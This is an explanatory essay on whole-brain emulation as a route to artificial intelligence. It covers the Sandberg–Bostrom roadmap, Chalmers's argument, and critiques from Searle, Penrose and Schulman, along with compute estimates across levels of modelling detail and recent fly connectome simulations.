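# Whole-brain emulation as a route to artificial intelligence, and the case against copying the human brain

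## What whole-brain emulation is

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the proposal to create a mind in software by scanning a brain in fine detail and running a computer model of its parts. A faithful enough model would answer questions, learn and make plans as the original brain would, because the same processes would be running on a computer. Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain. The idea interests people who work on artificial intelligence because it might produce a machine of human ability before anyone understands how intelligence works. The usual objection is that a brain contains a great deal that may have nothing to do with intelligence, and a copy would have to include all of it.

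### The parts of a brain

Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. A neuron takes in signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. These outgoing signals are spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. At the junction between two neurons, the synapse, an arriving spike usually releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the activity that passes through them, and over longer periods new ones form and old ones disappear. Learning and lasting memory depend on these changes, which are called plasticity. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which others. The map alone does not specify how strongly each connection acts or how readily each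 neuron fires.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the usual estimate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts roughly 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and reasoning depend. It puts another 69 billion in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

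The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. It comes from a 2009 study of the brains of four men aged 50 to 71, which found an average of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average man of 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with the highest count among the women below the lowest among the men. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), who helped produce the original figure, defended it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The uncertainty about neurons matters less for emulation than the uncertainty about synapses, because even the widest range for neurons, 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor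 of 1.6, while estimates for synapses differ tenfold.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old games console lets a modern computer run its games by reproducing, step by step, what the console's processor and memory did, without modelling the voltages inside the chips. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from which the field takes much of its vocabulary, applies this sense of the word to brains. It distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also matches the internal workings that produce them.

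A footnote in the roadmap makes the distinction exact. Take any system with a state x(t), inputs I and outputs O(t), where a rule f moves the state forward and a rule g turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of the system has its own state X, a rule F that updates the state, and a rule G that produces the outputs. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F also equals f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The model can therefore store its state in any format that suits the computer, as long as each brain state corresponds to one model state and both change by the same rule. This excludes a model whose state changes by a different rule and whose outputs match only because someone chose G to make them match.

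Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny initial difference grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A model that meets this standard may still behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved under slightly different noise. The definition also leaves open which properties of the brain a model must include, and the roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions.

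Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could learn to write in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions, perhaps convincingly. But if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible, while an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it, since many different brains could have produced the same pages.

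Recording more of the person's life would not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a lifetime's recording of experiences and actions, which they put at under 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, with the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> or more synaptic strengths. Each strength probably takes several bits to record, and a copy would also have to specify which of some 10<sup>22</sup> possible pairs of neurons the synapses join. The recording would hold too little information even if every bit were informative, and most would not be.

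All this is evidence against the diary model being a copy of its author. It is much weaker evidence against the model being intelligent, since a system could be excellent at chemistry or contract law without containing any information about anyone's childhood.

Zanichelli and colleagues also propose criteria to keep the word "emulation" from being used too freely. They rate a model on seven properties, including the accuracy of its wiring, the variety of its cell types and its plasticity, and set a minimum it must reach to count as a candidate emulation. The candidate's accuracy must then be measured separately. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the original brain. Since the cerebellum holds about four-fifths of human neurons, a perfect model of the entire cerebral cortex would fall far short of that threshold.

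### Scan, translate, run

Building an emulation takes three capabilities. The first is scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice under microscopes. This destroys the brain. The second is translation, in which software aligns the images, traces each neuron through them, finds the synapses, identifies the cell types and estimates the parameters for a mathematical model of each cell. The third is running the resulting model on a computer with enough memory and speed. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body in some environment, because people cut off from sensation and movement show mental deficits within days. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording the activity of living brains as a separate part of the work, because a sliced brain shows structure but no activity. Researchers need recordings from living animals both to set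 the model's parameters and to check whether the finished model behaves correctly.

### From Moravec to the 2025 reassessment

The idea is much older than this equipment. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones, and they credit the first careful technical analysis to a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already brought the idea to a wider public with his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program that reproduces the layer's signals, and gives the patient a button for switching between tissue and program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down a layer,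 until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that if uploads arrived before anyone could design a human-level AI, employers could make as many copies of a good worker as they were willing to pay for, and wages would fall steeply. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, held a two-day workshop for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, and the roadmap followed in 2008. Seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field again and found substantial advances in recording, mapping and modelling brains. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

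Moravec proposed uploading as a way for humans to keep up with intelligent machines, not as the way to build them. In *After Life*, those machines come from robotics, with robots gaining abilities a few at a time, much as animals did. Hanson's uploads are themselves the intelligent machines. People have wanted emulation for both purposes ever since, and a copy has to meet very different requirements for each.

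### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom's list of success levels shows how different.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
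| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with brain-like activity of the right general kind, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most memories and skills kept |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example to do every task in a normal human job |
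| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A copy that is correctly described as a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a, 1b and 2 are milestones in data collection, reached before any model is running. A model could reach level 3 even if it only slept. Level 4 is the first that requires it to act and learn like a member of its species, and at level 5 it must also resemble a particular individual. For an emulated pet, the test would be whether people who knew the animal could recognise it.

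The numbering is a little misleading at level 6, which groups three separate matters: holding a job, being conscious and being the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that it is not obvious how these relate to one another or how far levels 4 and 5 would bring them about. Their roadmap mostly keeps to levels 1 to 5.

To serve as a route to artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation must reach level 4, a model that behaves and learns like a typical human, or level 6a, a model that can do a human job. Either would be human-level AI by any ordinary standard, regardless of whose brain it came from. Sandberg and Bostrom think that success up to and including level 6a depends on no strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas level 6b assumes that the same mental state can occur in quite different physical materials.

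A level 4 emulation has a human's capacity to learn, but the definition doesn't require it to have learned anything useful. Hanson's economic argument relies on copies that can start work at once, without upbringing or training. Such copies must keep the professional skills of the person scanned, which is part of level 5. An AI developer who stopped at level 4 would have to train the emulation, which might be acceptable if it ran at high speed and could be copied once trained.

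Survival is a far more demanding goal than AI research. Moravec's patient needs at least level 5, then 6b and 6c, and it is unclear what experiment could establish the last two. A copy that behaved like a normal human being but remembered nothing of the patient's life would be no use to the patient, though it would be a major success for AI research. Occasionally a requirement matters more for the copy's usefulness than for survival. Some learned control of the body is in the spinal cord, so an emulation of the brain alone might be unable to control its simulated body for what would feel like months. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this would threaten personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain themselves, but it would seriously limit what the copy could do.

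In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom expected early emulations to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" well before the technology could preserve anyone's beliefs and personality. He also thought that even before this crude stage, the research would probably contribute to AI that borrows from the brain without copying it.

That kind of borrowing, known as brain-inspired or neuromorphic AI, is one of several alternatives to emulation in the article. It uses principles from the brain, such as learning from reward, but leaves out the biological detail. The top-down approach tries to derive intelligence from first principles, with little or no use of biology. Brute-force methods use computing power in place of insight, for instance by running genetic algorithms, which vary and select candidate programs over many generations. An indirect route would first improve human thinking, through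 genetic engineering and better institutions, and then leave those more capable people to build AI. Today's language models were made by training large artificial neural networks on enormous quantities of text, which doesn't require scanning a brain.

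## The argument that copying a brain would produce artificial intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the case for this route its most compact form. In outline, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If we do emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

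In this argument, "AI" means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "Before long" means within centuries, so the claim is more modest than it sounds. A "defeater" is anything that keeps people from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. A "machine" is any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, so the first premise does not imply that a brain resembles a computer.

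Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he doesn't see why the brain would be an exception. He gives two reasons for the second premise. A computer can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it could simulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. Scientists also keep getting better at modelling living systems, with no obvious limit to their progress. The third premise follows almost directly from his definition of emulation. A model counts as an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, and a system that behaves roughly as a human does is about as intelligent as a human, if intelligence is measured by behaviour.

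So if the argument fails, it is almost certainly because the second premise is false. A model that had every synapse in the right place but only twitched would not be an emulation in Chalmers's sense, so it would not be a counterexample to the third premise.

The argument is also meant to show only that human-level AI is possible. Chalmers leaves open whether emulation, machine learning or artificial evolution would get there first. The argument does not extend beyond the human level, because past a certain point better emulation does not produce a more intelligent brain, whereas a better learning algorithm might well produce a more intelligent system. Chalmers expects emulations to help mainly by speeding up the search for a method that people can keep improving.

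Sandberg and Bostrom had already broken the second premise down into assumptions, which they wanted to state openly so that experiments could test them.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Computability | A Turing machine can compute the brain's activity, or whatever it cannot compute makes no relevant difference to behaviour |
| Non-organicism | Builders need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the whole |
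| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the smallest parts in the model well enough to simulate them accurately |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that someone could really build can run the model |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires the brain and some of the body, but not all of it |

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. The necessary level of detail depends on the remaining item on the list, scale separation.

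### Whether a computer can do what a brain does

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both argue from Gödel's theorem that human thought is not computable. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following those rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody would know that about rules as complicated as a brain's. Penrose also proposes that the mathematician's ability comes from quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce.

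Chalmers answers that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers might build a device that exploits the same processes. This preserves the conclusion that there will be AI, but if Penrose were right, a brain scan running as software on ordinary computers would still fail. Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, raises a similar objection to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's suggestion that machines other than digital computers might replicate whatever goes on in the brain. Schulman considers that a different project from putting a mind on a computer.

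A better reply to Penrose is that nobody has found the quantum processes his argument requires. Sandberg and Bostrom cite calculations that the quantum states in question would break down within 10<sup>-20</sup> to 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons act. Supporters of the theory respond that some mechanism may protect the states for longer. If they are right, emulation would be far harder. One version of the theory places the effect in microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, of which the brain has perhaps 10<sup>16</sup>. If each held a single quantum bit, an ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10<sup>16</sup> bits to represent them all. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very unlikely that an emulation would have to include such quantum effects.

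They report that a simpler doubt is surprisingly common, which is that brains are analogue and computers are digital. A computer that stores a continuous signal as an M-bit number achieves a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log<sub>10</sub>(2<sup>M</sup>) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. Recordings of electrical fields in the brain commonly show fluctuations of around a millivolt against background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1, or 40 decibels. A seven-bit number already exceeds that ratio, and more bits would mostly record noise. Digital models would have a problem only if the brain relied on unlimited precision, and it is hard to see how warm, noisy tissue could.

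Hubert Dreyfus, another critic of AI, denied that thinking consists of following symbolic rules, but a model made of neurons does not assume that it does. The remaining objection is that something non-physical may affect the brain's activity. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it influences behaviour in a way no model could capture, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

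### Behaviour without understanding

John Searle objects to the third premise. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with English instructions for answering Chinese questions in Chinese symbols. People outside think the answers come from a native speaker, but the man understands none of them. Searle then considered a program that reproduces the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker, which is close to what an emulation would be. He replaced the computer with a man operating water pipes laid out like the speaker's synapses. The system still produces the right answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and nor do the two together. In his view, such a model copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce thoughts that are about something.

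In Searle's story, the pipes give correct answers. He was attacking the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has cognitive states, and did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. If an emulated chemist proposed a new synthesis that worked, it would be just as useful whether or not anything had understood it. Chalmers therefore stipulates that "intelligence" in his argument refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. He also thinks that Searle is wrong, and that a copy of the brain's internal computational structure would have its mental life too.

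Searle's thought experiment proves less than he wanted, even on its own terms. As Schulman points out, showing that one program could falsely appear to understand does not show that every program must. But with Chalmers's stipulation, the argument that copying a brain would produce artificial intelligence gives no assurance that an emulation would be conscious, which is the main concern for someone hoping to survive as one.

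### A body and its surroundings

Some philosophers hold that a brain on its own is only part of a mind. On the embodied view, the mind is partly made up of the body, so moving around is itself a form of cognition. The extended view goes further and counts some objects outside the body, such as a phone, as parts of their owner's mind. If either view is right, it is doubtful that copying a brain alone would reproduce a mind.

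Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is sceptical about emulation on other grounds but regards the embodied view as a small obstacle to it. The embodied view restricts the surroundings in which an emulation could think, but not the hardware that could run it. It is far easier to supply substitutes for senses and muscles, and some objects to interact with, than to make a working copy of a brain, so anyone who could make the copy could presumably supply these too.

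Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the mechanics of a body and its surroundings would take far less computing than simulating the brain. Extrapolating from a simulation of 30 arm muscles, they put a whole body of about 600 muscles at around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). Surroundings convincing to every sense would take several times as much, though early emulations could make do with something much cruder, like a video game. They estimate that a fairly simple model of the brain's neurons needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, over a thousand times as much as the body and convincing surroundings combined.

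The body's chemistry is harder to deal with, because hormones, nutrients and possibly immune signals affect the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think it somewhat likely that an emulation would need to model them, which could mean covering perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds. Their concentrations mostly change over seconds or longer, which is slow compared with neurons, so simulating them would take little computing power. Measuring their effects would add a good deal of work, but probably not enough to change Mandelbaum's ranking.

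### Understanding the parts but not the whole

Most of the route's appeal comes from non-organicism, the idea that a brain can be emulated without understanding why it is organised as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs the first kind of knowledge, which consists of a database of the brain's parts and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. They give the example of coherent oscillations, in which many neurons fire in rhythm. One theory is that the brain uses these rhythms to bind features into a concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of them will produce the rhythms, even if the modellers have never heard of the theory.

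Robin Hanson makes the same point with an analogy to emulating an old computer. He says in Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality* that nobody has to understand an old program to run it on an emulator, but anyone who rewrote it for the new computer would have to guess how it works.

Someone writing such an emulator can work from the old computer's specification, because engineers designed the machine. Brain modellers have no such specification, and Schulman's critique depends on this difference. Engineers build computers in layers, each independent of the workings of the one below, so the same program can run on chips with very different internal designs. Nobody designed the brain, so its layers may not be independent in this way. Changes in brain chemistry alter thought, and changes in the mind also alter the brain, which Schulman calls a "tangled hierarchy". A modeller who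 treats the neuron as a black box, reproducing only its inputs and outputs, has to infer its specification from observation and can never be sure that the specification is complete.

It is also unclear how accurate the copy would have to be. Schulman asks whether a duplicate computer processor would be good enough if it performed its operations correctly 95% of the time, or 99.9%. A program that executes billions of instructions would soon go wrong at either rate. In a blog post for The New Atlantis, Schulman responds to the common argument that brains are noisy and redundant, and must therefore tolerate approximation. A physicist also argued in the comments that neurons are so noisy that exact biological detail cannot matter to their function. Schulman answers that small errors may cancel out or add up, and that nobody knows which low-level details are just noise.

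The reply from noise works well for random errors, and it fits the roadmap's tolerance for errors smaller than the brain's own noise. But a model that leaves out a hormone, for example, is wrong in the same direction in every neuron the hormone affects, and there is no reason to expect redundancy to average out those errors.

Schulman's post lists four things that the builders of an emulation must identify:

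- the mind's program
- the instruction set in which the program is written
- the structure in the brain that carries out the instructions
- the physical properties of the brain that a model can ignore

The first is more than they need, for the reason Hanson gives. Schulman partly concedes this by accepting that people could have a completely accurate model of the brain and still not understand the mind. They cannot avoid the fourth.

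The science journalist John Horgan criticized two of the best-known simulations of the time in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*. At IBM, Dharmendra Modha had simulated about as many neurons as a cat's brain contains, but in highly simplified form. Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Lausanne used far more detailed neurons, and Markram said the IBM model was nowhere near as complex as even an ant's brain. Horgan dismissed both simulations because they had no senses or means of movement, and their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or in an epileptic seizure. He wrote that neuroscientists "don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out".

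The quarrel between Modha and Markram is decent evidence for that. Horgan's further complaint, that nobody knows the codes in which brains represent information, is a weaker objection to emulation, because a model that accurately reproduced the neurons' activity would reproduce the codes as well as the rhythms.

Builders who don't know which details of the brain matter can include nearly all of them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the first emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones, because nobody will yet know which details can be left out. Modelling at a finer level also requires less theory, because the basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, while the functions of whole brain areas are probably very complicated. Builders can therefore use computing power to make up for some of what they don't know. Schulman reports that Kurzweil thought having to model the brain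 below the level of the neuron might delay the project by only a decade or two.

This is too optimistic, because adding detail takes more than computing power. Researchers also have to measure the detail and model it correctly. Electron microscopes can show individual synapses but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels (the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents) are present. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov calls a biological neuron a "wicked complicated thing" and the units of artificial networks huge simplifications. Including fine detail therefore makes non-organicism easier to believe but the two tractability assumptions harder to believe.

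Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation requires some functional understanding. Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some grasp of higher-level brain function to test whether a model works. But they deny that full understanding has to come first. If it did, they add, people could probably use that understanding to build AI directly, and some of the reasons for emulation would disappear.

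For the rest, they propose trial and error on small nervous systems. Researchers would model the same circuit at several levels of detail and compare each model with the living circuit. If a coarse model responds to inputs as the circuit does, the detail it leaves out is unnecessary, at least for that circuit. Researchers could also start from the most detailed model available and simplify it until its behaviour changes. The retina is a promising subject because it is accessible and fairly well understood. Snails, fruit flies and *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, are also promising. Researchers could test memory by training an insect or a snail, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation gives the trained response. Mice or rats would follow, then larger mammals, then humans.

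This is a respectable answer to Schulman and Horgan, since engineers often find out by experiment what they cannot derive from theory. But researchers cannot tell why a model failed from the failure alone. Zanichelli and colleagues mention missing structural details, too little functional data and bad modelling choices as possible causes, and a first attempt could easily have all three problems. Success is ambiguous too, because emulating a worm can only show which details matter in a worm. Small animals do not do algebra, and if human reasoning depends on some feature that makes no difference in snails or mice, researchers will discover this late, when they are working on the largest and most expensive brain.

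Progress on the question has been slow. *Replication Ethics* (2017) says, much as the critics did, that emulation relies on knowing which features of the brain are functionally relevant, and that nobody knows whether neurons and synapses are enough. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still described the matter as unresolved and "strictly empirical". Their plan resembles the one from 2008, with more emphasis on collecting all the data first. Researchers would record neural activity, map the wiring and identify the molecules in the same individual worm, fish or fly, and then use models to find out which of these data an emulation needs.

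They also report a problem with treating the brain as a database to be filled. Nobody can yet reliably infer how neurons will behave from their structure, and recording their activity alone often leaves the model's parameters undetermined. Researchers also have to switch chosen neurons on or off and observe the effects. They cannot do this throughout a human brain, so a human emulation would depend on rules for inferring function from structure, learned in small animals and applied to large ones. Such rules would amount to a substantial theory of how neurons work, even if they explained nothing about intelligence.

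Schulman's last objection is that even if the copying succeeds, people who created AI without understanding it would have no idea how to control it, improve it or apply it to anything useful. The claim about usefulness seems wrong. Employers get useful work from people without understanding their brains, and an emulated accountant could presumably do accounts. Schulman has a point about improvement, which is close to Chalmers's remark that better copying does not yield greater intelligence. The claim about control is harder to judge. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the opposite hope, that an AI with an architecture like ours might be easier to align with human values.

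### Why the route looked attractive in 2008

Nobody in 2008 had a theory of intelligence, and emulation seemed to offer a way to build AI without one. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had an apparently well-defined goal that might be reached by extrapolating existing technology, whereas AI had no "clear metric" of how close it was to success. People could track progress towards emulation by the resolution of microscopes, the volume of tissue scanned and the price of computing. Mandelbaum takes the metric to be how close researchers are to replicating a complete brain's wiring. Biologists had set a precedent in 1986 by publishing the wiring of *C. elegans*. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if it required no more detail than models of neurons' electrical behaviour provide. In 2014 Sandberg estimated a 50% chance of human emulation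 by 2064.

AI had a poor record by comparison. Chalmers describes its history as optimistic predictions about one method after another, each followed by disappointment. He thought the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to when AI would arrive. In 2009, Schulman wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for computers after decades of effort. Language models now handle such stories easily, and their developers did not need a theory of how people understand stories. But this was hard to foresee, and it was reasonable to consider copying the brain, the one kind of system already known to have human intelligence.

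However, the metric was less clear than it looked, because advances in scanning and computing show how close the goal is only if one knows how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation would require 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10<sup>22</sup> for a model that includes the neurons' internal electrical states, and 10<sup>43</sup> for one that follows individual molecules. On their more optimistic projection of computer prices, a million dollars would buy enough speed for the first in 2019 and for the last in 2111. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that the field also still had no standard criteria for evaluating an emulation.

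## How much of the brain a copy must contain

Scale separation is the condition in which someone can predict events at a larger scale without tracking the smaller scale beneath it. For example, an emulator for an old games console can ignore the voltages inside the chips because the chips treat any voltage well above a threshold as a 1 and any voltage well below it as a 0. The 1s and 0s are enough to predict what the console will do next. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast scale separation with turbulence. In a turbulent fluid, swirls of every size affect one another, and there is no gap between large and small below which a modeller can safely ignore the detail. A model that tracks only the large swirls soon gets them wrong because the small ones alter them.

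The notation for emulation makes the condition more exact. Let x be the full state of a brain, down to its atoms, and let f be the rule by which that state changes, given inputs I. A modeller chooses a coarser description c(x), for example a list of every neuron's voltage and every synapse's strength. Scale separation holds at that level if there is some rule F for which, to within the brain's own noise,

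c(f(I, x)) = F(I, c(x))

An emulation can use a coarse description of the brain only if some rule updates that description directly and gives the same result as updating the whole brain and then describing it coarsely. If no such rule exists, two brains with identical coarse descriptions can do different things next because of details that the descriptions omit. A modeller could still fit a rule to recordings and get plausible activity, but the result would be a simulation at best, not an emulation. Moving to a finer level helps only if a suitable rule exists there. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if none exists at any level between atoms and the whole brain, emulation is infeasible.

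They cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's decisions about what it had sensed. Very small disturbances therefore sometimes grow into differences in behaviour, which might seem to put the brain closer to the turbulent fluid. This is a problem for models that average over large groups of neurons, but it does not show that a model must include anything smaller than a neuron.

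Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels below which a brain model might be able to leave out detail. A model might replace the chemistry of the synapse with a simple rule for how signals pass and how connection strengths change. At a finer level, it might track the concentrations of molecules without tracking each molecule. They think it less likely that a model could stop at minicolumns, small columns of neurons in the cortex, and ignore the neurons inside them.

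### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap's levels are adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for a human brain running in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Entities | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Functional modules, as in classic AI | 100 to 1,000, perhaps | no estimate | no estimate |
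| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 10<sup>7</sup> connections | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire spikes | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> as printed |
| 5 | Ion channels and currents in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>16</sup> variables | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
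| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10<sup>18</sup> variables | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10<sup>19</sup> variables | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10<sup>20</sup> variables | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes in the cell | 10<sup>21</sup> variables | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
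| 10 | Individual molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | about 10<sup>26</sup> atoms | no estimate | no estimate |

The last column is the number of entities multiplied by the operations each one needs per time step and the number of steps per second. For level 4, the roadmap assumes 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps, which gives 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. It lists 10<sup>18</sup>, apparently by mistake, since the other rows multiply correctly. The error matters little compared with the other uncertainties. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so correcting the error would delay their dates for level 4 by about that long.

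In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought capturing what is specific to an individual brain would require at least level 4, while others thought it would require at least level 5. The roadmap's acknowledgements name only thirteen participants, several of them philosophers, so the poll is little more than a record of informed opinion in a small group.

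The difference between levels 4 and 5 is easiest to see in the equations. A common level 4 model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage u:

τ du/dt = −(u − u<sub>rest</sub>) + R I(t)

Incoming current I raises the voltage u, which leaks back towards its resting value at a speed set by τ. R is the membrane's electrical resistance. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Simulating this takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard choice for level 5, includes separate sodium, potassium and leak currents, with channels that open and close as the voltage changes. It needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, so that one branch of a dendrite can respond differently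 from another.

Zanichelli and colleagues base their 2025 estimates on two cases. One uses integrate-and-fire neurons with simple synapses. The other uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. In the data behind the second case, a neuron costs 3.45 million FLOP/s and a synapse costs 80,000, which is eight operations at each of 10,000 steps per second. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that comes to

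(8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 3.45 × 10<sup>6</sup>) + (1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8 × 10<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total. If the brain has 1,000 trillion of them, the top of the usual range, the total rises to about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

For simpler neurons, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a range of one to ten million operations per second per neuron. That is roughly 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons.

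The five-compartment estimate is close to the corrected figure for level 4, but this is partly a coincidence, because the roadmap assumes about six times as many synapses and a tenth as many time steps. Comparing the estimate with the roadmap's level 5 is more informative. Both model the electrical behaviour inside neurons, but level 5 needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, about 700 times as much, because it gives each neuron about 10,000 compartments instead of five. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, but that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

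Neither of their cases includes neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how neurons respond), long-term plasticity or the non-neuronal cells called glia. Both therefore fall short of the same report's minimum for a candidate emulation, which includes several interacting neuromodulators and connections that can grow and disappear.

### Whether the wiring is enough

The easiest project would be to trace a connectome, put a standard model neuron at every node and run the resulting network. Researchers can try this in fruit flies because they have mapped the adult nervous system's wiring down to single synapses.

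*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a spiking network of 172,433 neurons built from a female fly's wiring. The network used all the parameters of an existing brain model at their published values, without any training. Coupled to a simulated body, it reached 95% of the odour sources in its test arenas. A control network, rewired so that every neuron kept the same number of connections and the same mix of excitatory and inhibitory ones, reached only 18%. Similarly, *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that several visual abilities emerged in a deliberately simple model based on the wiring and the geometry of the eye.

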